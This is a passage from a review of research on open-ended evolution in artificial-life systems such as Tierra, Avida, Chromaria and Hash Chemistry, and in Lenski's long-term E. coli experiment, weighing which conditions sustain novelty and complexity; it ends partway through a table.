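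Standish took the programs from a run of 6 billion executed instructions, pitted them against one another in pairs, and treated two as equivalent if they got the same results against all opponents. This left 26 distinct types. Program lengths rose from 80 to 526 instructions during the first 1.4 billion steps, but no type had a higher complexity score than the ancestor, which scored about 70. One program of 397 instructions, which appeared after 3.3 billion steps, scored only 34. Standish cautions that this was a single run and not an especially long one.

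Standish's follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, varied how much processor time programs get for their length. If all programs get equal time, short ones win. If time is proportional to length, programs grow until one takes up more than half the memory and has no room to copy itself, and then everything dies out. The study tested eleven settings at or near proportional time, mostly for 10 billion steps. A slight penalty on length worked best and produced one program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor. But that program appeared within the first 50 million steps, and after 4.1 billion steps only simple types arose.

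Standish also replaced Tierra's random number generator with one that draws on physical noise inside the computer. Standish reasoned that a deterministic program can't create information, so a world that runs on computed "randomness" has a ceiling on its complexity. Any benefit was too small to detect in this pilot study. Standish also suspected that researchers should measure the complexity of the whole ecosystem instead of individual organisms. On Earth, the complexity of individual animals has shown little clear trend since the Cambrian, while ecosystems have become much more diverse. Tierra's web of hosts and parasites might likewise have grown more complex while its individual programs did not, but Standish knew of no good way to measure that.

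### Avida

Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami created Avida in 1993, inspired by Tierra. Its programs also copy themselves, but they can earn extra processor time by performing tasks the experimenter has chosen. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine logic tasks. The easiest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU checks bit by bit whether two numbers match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Performing EQU takes at least five NANDs, correctly coordinated with other instructions.

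Each population had 3,600 programs and ran for about 16,000 generations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations went through more genomes. When they withdrew the reward for only one or two of the simpler tasks, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler tasks, but not for any particular one.

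Organisms in Avida grow more complex until they can perform every task that is rewarded. In the population that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, the winning lineage could perform all nine tasks by the 306th of its 344 mutational steps. There were no more tasks to reward, so evolution could then only make it copy itself more efficiently. As Taylor points out, the drive towards complexity in this experiment came from the designers. They could reward more tasks, but the novelty would then depend on people thinking of new ones.

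### Too few reachable forms

Taylor attributes much of the stagnation to the substrate. A Tierran program is always one string of instructions with one processor of fixed design, so nothing like the transition from single cells to animals can happen. Programs also have few ways to interact. They can find, read and run a neighbour's code, which explains why most of Tierra's best inventions were variations on parasitism. Agents in Polyworld, a simulated ecology of animal-like creatures, have seven built-in actions, such as eating and mating, and can't evolve new ones.

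Taylor contrasts these worlds with Karl Sims's virtual creatures, which competed for control of a cube in a simulated world with realistic physics. Their bodies could push, block or cover things in ways that nobody had specified in advance, and Taylor ranks the resulting arms races among the most impressive results in the field. But Sims also used fitness functions, and the systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the physics was responsible for the better results.

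Evolution may never find a form that the substrate allows, even if the substrate permits any computation. What it can find depends on which designs are a few survivable mutations away from existing ones. The Tierra runs that got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions used the same instruction set as the run that reached 22. Ray concluded that the stuck runs had settled on local optima, designs that no small change could easily improve. Avida has about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible genomes of the ancestor's length, and the populations that never found EQU tested about 20 million each.

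### An environment that does not respond

In a fixed environment, adaptation can finish. Ray expected Tierra to escape this because programs adapt to one another, and each adaptation changes the conditions for the rest. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea in Avida. Harder tasks no longer brought a larger reward. A host could get its resources by performing any one of the nine tasks, but a parasite that performed the same task could infect it and take 80% of its processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

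The researchers then changed one thing at a time. When they removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites. In a second version, they kept the mix of parasites fixed from the halfway point. In a third, they replayed the changes recorded in an earlier run, so the parasites varied but did not respond to the current hosts. Hosts in the second and third versions became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve in response.

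Arms races between hosts and parasites often repeat themselves, with hosts returning to old defences once parasites no longer target them. Zaman and colleagues found that the parasites in their experiments often performed four or five tasks, so they could still infect hosts that returned to an old task. Hosts had to switch to new tasks, which were usually harder. When the researchers kept only one host and one parasite after each round, to prevent a diverse population from building up, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

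Complexity levelled off even with evolving parasites. Populations that started with EQU, the hardest task available, lost complexity and settled at about the same level as populations that started with the easiest task. Because populations approached this level from both above and below, more time would probably not raise it. But the experiment offered no task harder than EQU, so it can't show how far an arms race would go in a richer world.

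### One type wins everywhere

If all programs compete for the same resource, the fastest copier can replace everything else and leave evolution with fewer starting points. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes such takeovers as the normal course of selection in Avida. Zaman and colleagues saw the effects of takeovers in the family trees of their digital hosts. When the hosts evolved without parasites, the last ancestor shared by all survivors typically lived 70% of the way through the run. Adding parasites typically moved that ancestor back to the first 3%, so separate lineages had coexisted for nearly the whole run.

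Trade-offs can also prevent one type from taking over. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* uses a model in which the researchers could set how much being good at consuming one resource reduces an organism's ability to consume others. With these trade-offs, populations split into specialists, whereas a single generalist would be expected to take over without them. Frequency-dependent selection then protected the rare types, because a variant's success depended on which other variants were present.

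Ray ran a similar test in Tierra with mutation switched off. A community of hosts of 20 different sizes shrank to 8 sizes after 30 million instructions. When Ray added one type of parasite to the same community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Because mutation was off, the test could show only that parasites preserve existing variety. A lack of variety also doesn't always stop new kinds of program from evolving, since Tierra's cooperating programs evolved after hyper-parasites had made the population nearly uniform.

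### New structures disappear before they can improve

A new structure usually works badly at first, and it has to compete immediately with old ones that selection has refined for thousands of generations. This would explain why EQU never evolved when the simpler tasks earned no reward, since selection would not have favored the parts needed to build it.

Some useful steps are harmful when they first occur. In 5 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU reduced fitness, and in 3 of those 5, EQU did not work without that earlier mutation. One such mutation cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. If they had died out slightly sooner, the population could not have evolved EQU by that route.

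Besides protection, new structures need something that rewards their improvement. When Standish removed the penalty on length in Tierra, extra code could survive, and it accumulated as junk.

### Runs too short or too small

Most of the worlds Taylor reviewed held a few hundred or a few thousand organisms, and the largest held about 12,000. In surveys of wild species, the median population needed for long-term survival was about 5,000, and a food chain needs far more organisms at the bottom. Taylor warns against applying biological figures directly to software, but thinks small populations probably limit these systems.

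The evidence that larger populations would help is mixed. In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, larger populations reached a higher plateau, but the gains stopped beyond about 1,000 organisms. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, note that population size also changes how evolution works, because selection is weaker and chance matters more in smaller populations.

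It is harder to rule out that the runs were too short, because no finite run can prove that nothing new would have happened later. Ray's slowest run made a sudden jump after more than a billion instructions, and anyone who had stopped it at a billion would have reported a permanent plateau. Standish notes that individual organisms on Earth stayed at roughly the same complexity for life's first 2 billion years.

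### Genesis: activity without growth

*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) tested two of these ideas in a new system. It is a short, single-author workshop paper, so its results are preliminary.

The first experiment gradually removed the fitness function in 12 runs, each with 512 agents and 10,000 generations. Agents then had to stay within physical limits, including an energy requirement that rose with genome length. Agents survived if no rival beat them overall on measures such as energy efficiency. One mechanism adjusted the limits to keep 70–90% of the population viable. Another cut back dominant lineages and reintroduced old genomes from an archive whenever novelty fell too low.

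Seven of the 12 runs stayed active, which by Sharma's definition means that typically at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. In all seven active runs, phenotype complexity, the compressed size of a description of what the agents were and did, levelled off at 140 to 155. The phrase "without a fitness function" needs qualifying, because Sharma still chose the measures on which agents competed. Removing either support mechanism raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%, so the activity depended on outside intervention that nature doesn't provide.

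The second experiment tested niche construction, in which organisms change their environment in ways that alter later selection. In 10 runs of 50,000 generations, agents could release a chemical that outlasted them. In 10 sham runs, they incurred the same penalty but released nothing. The chemical built up in the real runs, but in both groups the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 and phenotype complexity was 0.00.

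Sharma concludes that niche construction alone does not break the plateau, but the data support only a narrower claim. Phenotype complexity was at least 140 in the first experiment's successful runs but zero in this one, so these populations were not at the plateau the experiment was meant to break. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The agents' behaviour also never came to depend on the chemical. They changed their environment, but there is no sign that this altered selection, which is the part of niche construction that matters.

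A third experiment gave new types temporary protection by grouping similar agents into species. Real and sham runs then began to differ in genome size and number of species. But the experiment used only two random seeds and 500 generations, and Sharma also changed how genomes encode agents, so the difference could come from the protection, the new encoding, or chance.

Despite these weaknesses, Genesis illustrates the difference between sustained activity, in which changes keep spreading and lasting, and open-ended growth in Sharma's stricter sense, in which complexity also keeps rising. No Genesis experiment has achieved open-ended growth. In Standish's Tierra run, too, new and longer programs kept appearing, but none was more complex than the first. Measuring activity alone can therefore miss a plateau in complexity, but flat complexity doesn't prove that novelty has stopped. Dolson and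 colleagues score novelty and complexity separately.

### Which explanations have experiments tested?

Researchers have tested several of the explanations by adding or removing one factor.

| Suspected cause | Factor changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive environment | Evolving parasites (Zaman and colleagues) | Much higher complexity, which still levelled off |
| Unresponsive environment | Lasting chemical traces (Sharma) | None, but the test was weak |
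| One type wins | A parasite, with mutation off (Ray) | Twice as many sizes survived; novelty not tested |
| New structures eliminated early | Rewards for simpler tasks (Lenski and colleagues) | Without them, EQU never evolved |
| Populations too small | Number of organisms (*A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*) | Higher plateau, up to about 1,000 organisms |

The evidence is strongest for a responsive environment and for useful intermediate steps, because in both cases the researchers compared two groups of 50 populations and found a large difference. But both results come from Avida and concern the same nine tasks.

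Artificial worlds may stop producing anything new because their substrate offers too few reachable forms. This conjecture fits Tierra's history well, but it is hard to test because a new instruction set also changes which mutations are survivable and how organisms can interact. Sharma plans an experiment with 100 worlds whose physical rules evolve. Taylor asks whether evolution needs outside shocks, such as the meteor impacts behind some mass extinctions, and this is also unresolved. None of the changes in the table removed a plateau, and the successful ones only raised it. Open-ended evolution could need several factors at once, or the substrate could set a ceiling whatever else researchers change.

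## What has kept artificial evolution going for longer?

If open-ended evolution needs several factors at once, researchers who change one factor at a time in Tierra or Avida may never see it. Some researchers therefore list the features they think an open-ended world must have, build a world with all of them, and then remove some.

### Two lists of requirements

*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) proposes five requirements and claims that any world meeting all of them would be open-ended.

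1. *Robust reproduction.* Individuals must survive disturbances long enough to leave at least one copy. Ray secured this in Tierra by stopping programs from overwriting one another, but the same rule limits how programs can interact.
2. *A rich medium.* The world must allow a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions.
3. *More complex offspring.* Parents must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves, either alone or by combining with others, as when bacteria exchange genes.
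4. *Mutational pathways.* Small changes must often lead from one workable organism to another, so that lineages don't get stuck.
5. *Continued drive.* Something must keep changing what counts as fit. In nature, this is mostly other organisms, which are evolving too.

Taylor argues for the list of requirements using biology and the history of earlier systems, but doesn't test it with an experiment. The requirement for drive would be especially hard to test, because anyone can explain a stalled world by saying it lacked drive.

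*Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) proposes four conditions that are easier to switch off. First, an organism must meet some non-trivial minimal criterion before it can reproduce. Second, new organisms must create new ways of meeting that criterion, as trees made giraffes possible. Third, organisms must decide for themselves where they interact and with what. Fourth, the way the world represents organisms must not limit their size or complexity.

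Both lists include the last point and the idea that organisms must create opportunities for one another. Taylor also names competition for limited resources as one source of the selection that evolution needs, but Soros and Stanley deliberately leave it out because any ranking of organisms may eliminate one that would have led to something better. A minimal criterion only separates organisms that pass from those that fail, without ranking them. Soros and Stanley call their conditions necessary and leave open whether they are sufficient.

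### Chromaria: what happens when a condition is missing

Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test their list. Its creatures are coloured shapes that appear at the centre of a flat white area with coloured borders. Each creature sees the ground beneath and ahead of it through a grid of 100 colour sensors, and an evolved neural network steers it. It gets one attempt to plant itself, and the minimal criterion for success is that the colours of its body roughly match the colours it sees. Creatures that succeed stay where they are permanently and have offspring, and the rest disappear.

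At first, creatures can find suitable places to plant only at the borders. But every planted body adds its colours to the ground, so a creature with a new pattern creates sites where creatures with other new patterns can plant. Creatures don't compete, because each one that plants gets a turn to reproduce.

In the first comparison, Soros and Stanley made creatures unable to sense one another, so planted bodies offered no new sites and the opportunities stayed as they had been at the start. They ran five normal and five altered worlds with each of two sets of border colours, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread and diversified in all ten normal runs and in none of the altered ones. Creatures' positions along their routes also varied 2.5 to 3.4 times as much in the normal runs. Evolution clearly got further with new opportunities than without them, but runs of this length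 can't show that it would have kept going in a normal world.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, then varied the minimal criterion by changing how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. To track variety, they divided all possible body colours into 216 categories and counted how many the population had ever occupied.

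| Required match | Runs | Average categories reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world barely changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, coherent change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Chaos, then an end to planting |

With no minimal criterion, every creature had offspring regardless of what it did. Mutations that damaged planting behaviour spread freely, until no creature even tried to plant and many just ran into walls. Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. But body colours in these runs remained highly varied after planting had stopped, so the creatures had lost competent behaviour rather than variety itself. The worlds without a criterion would have ranked among the best if measured only by the number of colours.

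Richer surroundings didn't always produce more sophisticated creatures. With the 87.5% criterion, the ground eventually became such a jumble of colours that some creatures ignored it and instead moved in a smooth arc, planting when their compass reached a certain heading.

*Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) describes the Chromaria work as the first systematic test of such a list in an artificial world. The experiments in the 2014 and 2016 papers tested the minimal criterion and the creation of new opportunities, but did not remove creatures' control over their own interactions or the room for growing complexity.

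### Hash Chemistry: scoring groups of any size

A simulated world can allow complexity to grow by letting groups of things compete as units. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry does this with a hash function, a standard piece of software that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number. The same input always gives the same number, but a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. Because the input can be any length, the function can score a single particle, a pair or a group of ten thousand. Groups with higher scores replace groups with lower ones.

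Sayama calls the resulting jump in the number of possibilities a cardinality leap. Suppose there are 1,000 types of particle. They can form 500,500 different pairs and about 167 million different trios, even ignoring how the particles are arranged. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* candidates scores *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The best single particle would then score about 0.999 and the best pair about 0.999998, so a larger group can nearly always beat the current best.

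This arithmetic also shows that the improvements soon become minute, though there is always a better pattern to find. Neighbouring patterns have unrelated scores, so finding a good pattern doesn't help locate a better one, which fits poorly with Taylor's requirement for mutational pathways. Packard and colleagues raise a different concern, that the hash function is a fitness function chosen in advance.

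*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews how its model developed. In the original version, particles moved in a continuous space and the computer scored groups of neighbours. Crowding made this version very slow, and the growth of groups was limited. A version without space was fast, and its groups kept getting larger, but selection was so strong that little diversity survived. A third version put particles on a grid without defining where one individual ended and the next began, and it produced no meaningful adaptation.

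The current version, Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry, treats every connected patch of occupied cells on a grid as an individual. In each contest, the computer picks two occupied cells at random, scores the patches they belong to and copies the winner over the loser's location. Cells also occasionally die or mutate. Average scores rise at first, but they fall once patches crowd together and start to damage one another. This partly addresses the concern about a preset fitness function, because a patch's survival also depends on its neighbours.

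### Local contests and contests that depend on the opponent

Horiguchi and Sayama changed two rules of this version. One sets how far apart two competing patches can be, from 10 cells up to the full width of the grid. The other sets the share of contests in which the two patches are scored together instead of separately. To score them together, the computer combines them into one list and hashes it. The first patch wins if the result is above 0.5, and otherwise the second wins. Patch A can then beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Separate scores don't allow such cycles because they always rank all patches in a single order.

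They tried 60 combinations of ten distances and six shares, running each combination 30 times. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, or roughly 2,000 generations, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with 1,000 possible cell types.

When patches competed across the whole grid on separate scores, one type usually took over and left little variation. Limiting the distance between competitors produced larger patches, especially when few contests depended on the opponent, because regions could evolve separately and a winner took longer to spread. Both changes also increased the number of runs in which the population grew at all.

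The number of pattern types was highest when about 40% of contests depended on the opponent, a case of frequency-dependent selection. When all contests depended on the opponent and patches competed across the whole grid, no type took over, but patches stayed small and simple. Horiguchi and Sayama infer that evolution also needs some lasting qualities that make an individual competitive against anyone, because otherwise selection has nothing to accumulate.

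When contests were local and 20% of them were opponent-dependent, a leading type coexisted with many rivals. Horiguchi and Sayama call this setting optimal, partly based on a score that multiplies the number of successful runs, the size of patches and the number of types. They acknowledge that the score isn't rigorous, and they left out failed runs when measuring size and variety. The broad pattern across 60 combinations is more convincing than any exact optimum.

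Counting types also has limits. In longer runs on a 200-by-200 grid, patches stayed at two or three cells on average, yet the number of types ever seen was still climbing after 20,000 steps. There are so many possible trios that the count could keep rising for a very long time with each new type being just another small patch. Most of these new types are variation, in the terms of Banzhaf and colleagues.

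### When a larger space let one pattern take over

Horiguchi and Sayama also enlarged the grid, keeping the original rules under which patches compete everywhere on separate scores. Patches stayed small on grids up to 300 cells wide. In five to seven of every ten runs on grids between 320 and 400 cells wide, a single patch grew to tens of thousands of cells. That patch monopolised reproduction, and its hash score no longer mattered much.

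The cause lies in how the computer chooses contestants. It picks occupied cells, so a patch with more cells enters more contests. If a patch has *s* of the *N* occupied cells, its chance of entering a given contest is

1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)<sup>2</sup>, or roughly 2*s*/*N* for a small patch.

When 10,000 cells are occupied, a patch of 3 cells enters about 0.06% of contests and a patch of 1,000 cells enters 19%. Larger patches therefore get more chances to copy themselves, and copies that join up form an even larger patch, which enters more contests.

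Small grids had avoided takeover by a giant only because their edges cut off any part of a copied patch that stuck out. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, so that a patch leaving on the right reappeared on the left, a giant took over in 29 of 30 runs, including some on grids only 200 cells wide. Wherever a giant appeared, it filled about 65% of the grid. A higher mutation rate made takeovers easier, and a higher death rate made them rarer or prevented them.

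Local competition might prevent such takeovers, but these experiments didn't test this, because they all used global competition. Discouragingly, in one of the earlier runs on the small grid, a patch grew explosively even though contests were limited to a distance of 10 cells.

### What larger worlds add

In other systems, larger worlds have helped, though with diminishing returns. The clearest case is Geb, where selection comes from other agents rather than a designer's score. Channon found that maximum complexity in Geb grows logarithmically with size, so each doubling adds about the same small amount. Packard and colleagues report that complexity is limited by the length of the world or the number of neurons an agent may have, whichever is smaller. Raising only one therefore soon stops helping.

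Larger worlds can also hold more variety. Flow-Lenia is a grid world in which matter flows from cell to cell, carrying the rules that govern how it moves. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* reports on 1,680 simulations of 40 varied worlds, each rerun at six sizes and seven durations. In the longest runs, worlds with 36 times the area ended with an average of about 182 distinct rules instead of 47, and control of the matter was spread more evenly among them. Some contained structures larger than the original grid, although these may have been temporary.

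Four times as many rules is still a modest gain for 36 times the area. Total evolutionary activity also grew with size, but activity per unit of matter and time generally fell. Increasing the size therefore gave these worlds more of what they already produced. In Hash Chemistry, it also removed the barrier that had kept one pattern from taking over.

### New problems along with new solvers

Another approach is to evolve the problems themselves, so that people don't have to keep inventing tasks as they did for Avida. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley did this in 2019 with the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, which trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses. POET creates courses by altering existing ones, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. This applies a minimal criterion to problems instead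 of organisms. From time to time, POET also tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

POET's walkers learned to cross some courses that walkers trained on those courses from scratch could not. Skills learned on one course had helped walkers cross another, in ways that nobody planned. But POET could not invent new kinds of obstacle. It could only combine and enlarge the kinds its designers had chosen, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground.

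*Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies evolution to whole worlds, each of which is a Petri Dish neural cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states, and in the neural kind a neural network supplies the update rule. In the Petri Dish version, several networks share a grid, attack and defend cells, and keep learning how to occupy more territory. Without intervention, such a world often freezes, turns into noise or is taken over by a single network.

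Berdica and colleagues ran 30 of these worlds for 500 rounds. After each round, they scored every world on how much its behaviour differed from an archive of past behaviour, and on how different it looked from the other 29, as judged by an image-recognition model. Every fifth round, they replaced the bottom quarter with altered copies of worlds from the top quarter. The copies inherited the trained networks and the current state of the grid, so evolution could build on half-developed ecosystems.

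Travelling spirals and moving clusters appeared, as did groups that ejected smaller groups to colonise distant areas. In worlds with seven networks, several coexisted at every recorded moment, and network diversity averaged about 82% of its maximum. For comparison, worlds with the standard fixed settings produced noise, and those with random settings produced some regular cycles.

Berdica and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a sign of true open-endedness. Average novelty scores rose after an initial fall, but the procedure selected for novelty. A separate measure of complexity, which is low for both order and noise, settled at a steady level. The comparison with the other settings rests mostly on selected images. As in Genesis, variety also depended on outside intervention, because the selection procedure removed worlds that had become dull. The result is strong evidence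 that such a procedure can keep variety going in worlds that tend to lose it, but only weakly suggests that the worlds would sustain variety by themselves.

### Groups that act as individuals

Some of the largest increases in complexity on Earth came from major transitions. Such a transition is possible in DISHTINY, the system behind the digital cells that Moreno and colleagues followed through 101 sessions. Its cells collect a resource and use it to reproduce into neighbouring squares. A parent can keep its offspring in its own group or have it start a new one. Cells in larger groups collect more of the resource, up to a group size of 12, but groups much larger than that incur a steep penalty.

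The first groups were small, but in the fifteenth session a larger symmetrical form appeared, and in the sixteenth a horizontal bar. About thirty sessions later, groups evolved a second spurt of growth in the vertical direction. The number of genome sites that affected fitness peaked at 48 around the fortieth session, then levelled off and declined. Some of the decline may be an artefact. Later programs ran more slowly, so the contests used to detect these sites covered less simulated time.

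Moreno and colleagues also found that a second lineage affected which changes were useful. They compared the main lineage's populations from before and after each session. In four sessions, the newer population did worse than the older one when they competed alone, but better when the second lineage was also present. This supports Taylor's point that other evolving organisms drive evolution. However, the researchers had helped the second lineage survive by penalising any lineage that made up more than half the population.

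The experiment can't show whether higher-level individuals prolong evolution, because it had no comparison run without groups. The designers also supplied the means of forming groups and the reward for doing so. It would be much stronger evidence if a new level of individual, and then another above it, evolved without that help. Packard and colleagues note a view that even biology's major transitions were lucky events that may never happen again, though each could still open the way to many further adaptations.

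### Which conditions have experiments shown to matter?

In the table, "necessary" means that evolution stagnated when researchers removed the condition, and "helpful" means that adding it improved some measure. "Only present" means that a system had the condition but nobody compared it with a version that lacked it. Both "necessary" results come from one world, Chromaria, and those conditions might not be necessary in others.

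| Condition | System | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimal criterion for reproduction | Chromaria | Without it, competent behaviour disappeared; a very strict one also caused stagnation | Necessary there |
| Organisms create opportunities for others | Chromaria | Without it, populations never spread beyond their starting conditions | Necessary there |
| Local competition | Hash Chemistry | Larger patterns and regional differences | Helpful |
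| Contests that depend on the opponent | Hash Chemistry | Most pattern types at a share of about 40%; small, simple patterns at 100% | Helpful in moderation |
| A larger world | Geb | Maximum complexity grew logarithmically | Helpful, with diminishing returns |
| A larger world | Flow-Lenia | More rules, shared more evenly; less activity per unit of matter | Helpful, with diminishing returns |
| A larger world | Hash Chemistry with global competition | One giant pattern often took over | Harmful |
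| Problems that evolve with their solvers | POET | Walkers crossed courses that defeated direct training | Helpful |
| Selection among worlds for novelty | Petri Dish neural cellular automata | Several networks coexisted throughout | Helpful, mostly on visual evidence |
| Higher-level individuals | DISHTINY | Ten body forms; complexity peaked and then declined | Only present |
| Room for unlimited size | Chromaria, Hash Chemistry | No comparison | Only present |

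## Are life and technology open-ended, and could any process stay so forever?

Researchers who think open-ended worlds are possible usually point to life on Earth and to human technology. Each is a single history that nobody can rerun, so the nearest thing to a controlled test is a laboratory experiment on bacteria that began in 1988.

### Lenski's bacteria

Richard Lenski started the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log<sub>2</sub> 100). LTEE's *Return of the coli* records that the populations moved from Texas back to Michigan State University in September 2025, at generation 82,000.

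Researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations. Frozen bacteria can be revived, so descendants can compete against their own ancestors. Relative fitness, *w*, is the ratio of their growth rates while they share a flask. Because the environment hardly changes from day to day, one might expect fitness to approach a ceiling. In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where *t* is the number of generations:

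- Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)
- Power law: w = (0.00515*t* + 1)<sup>0.0950</sup>

The hyperbolic curve can never exceed a fitness of about 1.70, while the power law has no ceiling. The power law fitted better. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves on another 10,000 generations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbolic curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. In more than 1,100 competitions, the nine populations they could measure gained 5.1% on average.

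The evidence against a ceiling is good, but the two curves are closer than this suggests. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, refitted both curves to the data from the first 50,000 generations. The power law explained 70.1% of the variation and the hyperbolic curve 68.2%. The power law also fit better when they measured fitness per day instead of per generation. However, they constructed a hypothetical population whose fitness levels off on one of these measures and keeps rising on the other. Shorter experiments can hardly separate the curves. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compared several models on yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations and could not reject any of them.

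Fitness can increase without limit and still increase very slowly. Under the fitted power law, the bacteria would reach twice their ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or roughly 120 years. Reaching four times its fitness would take about 420 million generations, or 175,000 years. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* explains that adaptation slows both because lineages with different useful mutations compete with one another and because a given mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit.

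Rising fitness is also different from novelty, since a bacterium that grows slightly faster on glucose is still doing what its ancestor did. The LTEE's most striking novelty arose in a single population, which evolved the ability to feed on the citrate that had been in the medium all along. The standard fitness test does not work on that population, so Lenski and colleagues had to leave it out of their fitness curves.

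Adaptation can continue even when separate populations keep evolving in the same ways. In *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024) gave bacteria no new food for six years. The bacteria kept adapting genetically throughout, but largely through the same mutations in separate populations.

### Fossils and patents

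In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues applied evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long components persist, to families of organisms in the fossil record. Both diversity and total activity kept growing, so they placed life on Earth in the unbounded class. Nobody can build a neutral shadow of the Earth, a copy in which selection is random, so they assumed that a family in the fossil record had probably persisted because it was well adapted. This is plausible for most families, but it also counts some that survived by luck. Younger rocks also tend to preserve more fossils, which exaggerates the rise in diversity.

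For technology, the main evidence is the patent study by Bedau and colleagues, in which an algorithm learned the categories as it went. Packard and colleagues report that new clusters of related inventions, corresponding to industries, kept forming. They see this as a way to measure what is "interesting", because a new cluster counts only if it is statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect.

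This is better evidence than a count of patents, which could rise through mere variation. However, people wrote all the patents, so the study can't separate the open-endedness of technology from that of its inventors. It also covers a short stretch of history. Like the fossil study, it supports the claim that novelty has continued so far, which is weaker than the claim that novelty has no limit.

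### Is life's complexity driven upward?

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than the first cells. Some biologists attribute this to a general drive towards complexity, for instance from arms races between predators and prey. Stephen Jay Gould argued that no such drive is needed. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity.

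In a simple model of this, many lineages start at the minimum, and at each step a lineage's complexity is equally likely to rise or fall by one unit, except that a lineage at the minimum stays there instead of falling. The lineages average about 7.5 units above the minimum after 100 steps and about 79 after 10,000, although nothing in the model favours complexity. The minimum remains the most common value, much as bacteria remain abundant today.

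If complexity is driven, most lineages already far above the minimum should still be gaining it, whereas if it only spreads, about as many should be losing it as gaining it. Parasites that have lost organs show that losses are common in some groups, but which pattern holds can differ between groups and between measures of complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* cites recent arguments that increases are concentrated in a few lineages and often have nothing to do with adaptation.

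Both explanations allow maximum complexity to keep growing, but passive spread is slow. In the model, a hundred times as many steps gives only about ten times the average complexity. A process that relied on passive spread would take longer and longer to make each gain of the same size, even if its substrate allowed unlimited complexity.

### Finite worlds must repeat

A closed, deterministic system with a finite number of states must eventually repeat. Once it has visited every state it can reach, it must return to an earlier one, and it then follows the same path again because each state always has the same successor. A row of *w* cells, each either 0 or 1, has 2<sup>w</sup> states, so it must start repeating within 2<sup>w</sup> steps, a limit called the Poincaré recurrence time.

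*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) uses this limit to define open-endedness for finite systems. The paper divides a system into an "organism" and an "environment", and counts the organism as open-ended only if its evolution is both unbounded and innovative. Its evolution is unbounded if its states, or the rules that update them, go on without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated organism of the same size. It is innovative if no isolated organism with a fixed rule could produce the same sequence of states.

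Adams and colleagues modelled organisms as rows of three to seven cells. Each cell updates according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible triplets of values, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, rules. An organism with a fixed rule cannot be open-ended by their definition, so they let the rule change in three ways.

In the state-dependent version, the rule's output for a triplet flips if that triplet is at least as common in the organism as in the environment. In the externally driven version, the environment has eight cells, which give the eight outputs of the next rule. In the random version, each output has a 50% chance of flipping at every step. The table shows the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

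| Cells in organism | Recurrence limit (steps) | State-dependent, environment of equal size | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as large | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
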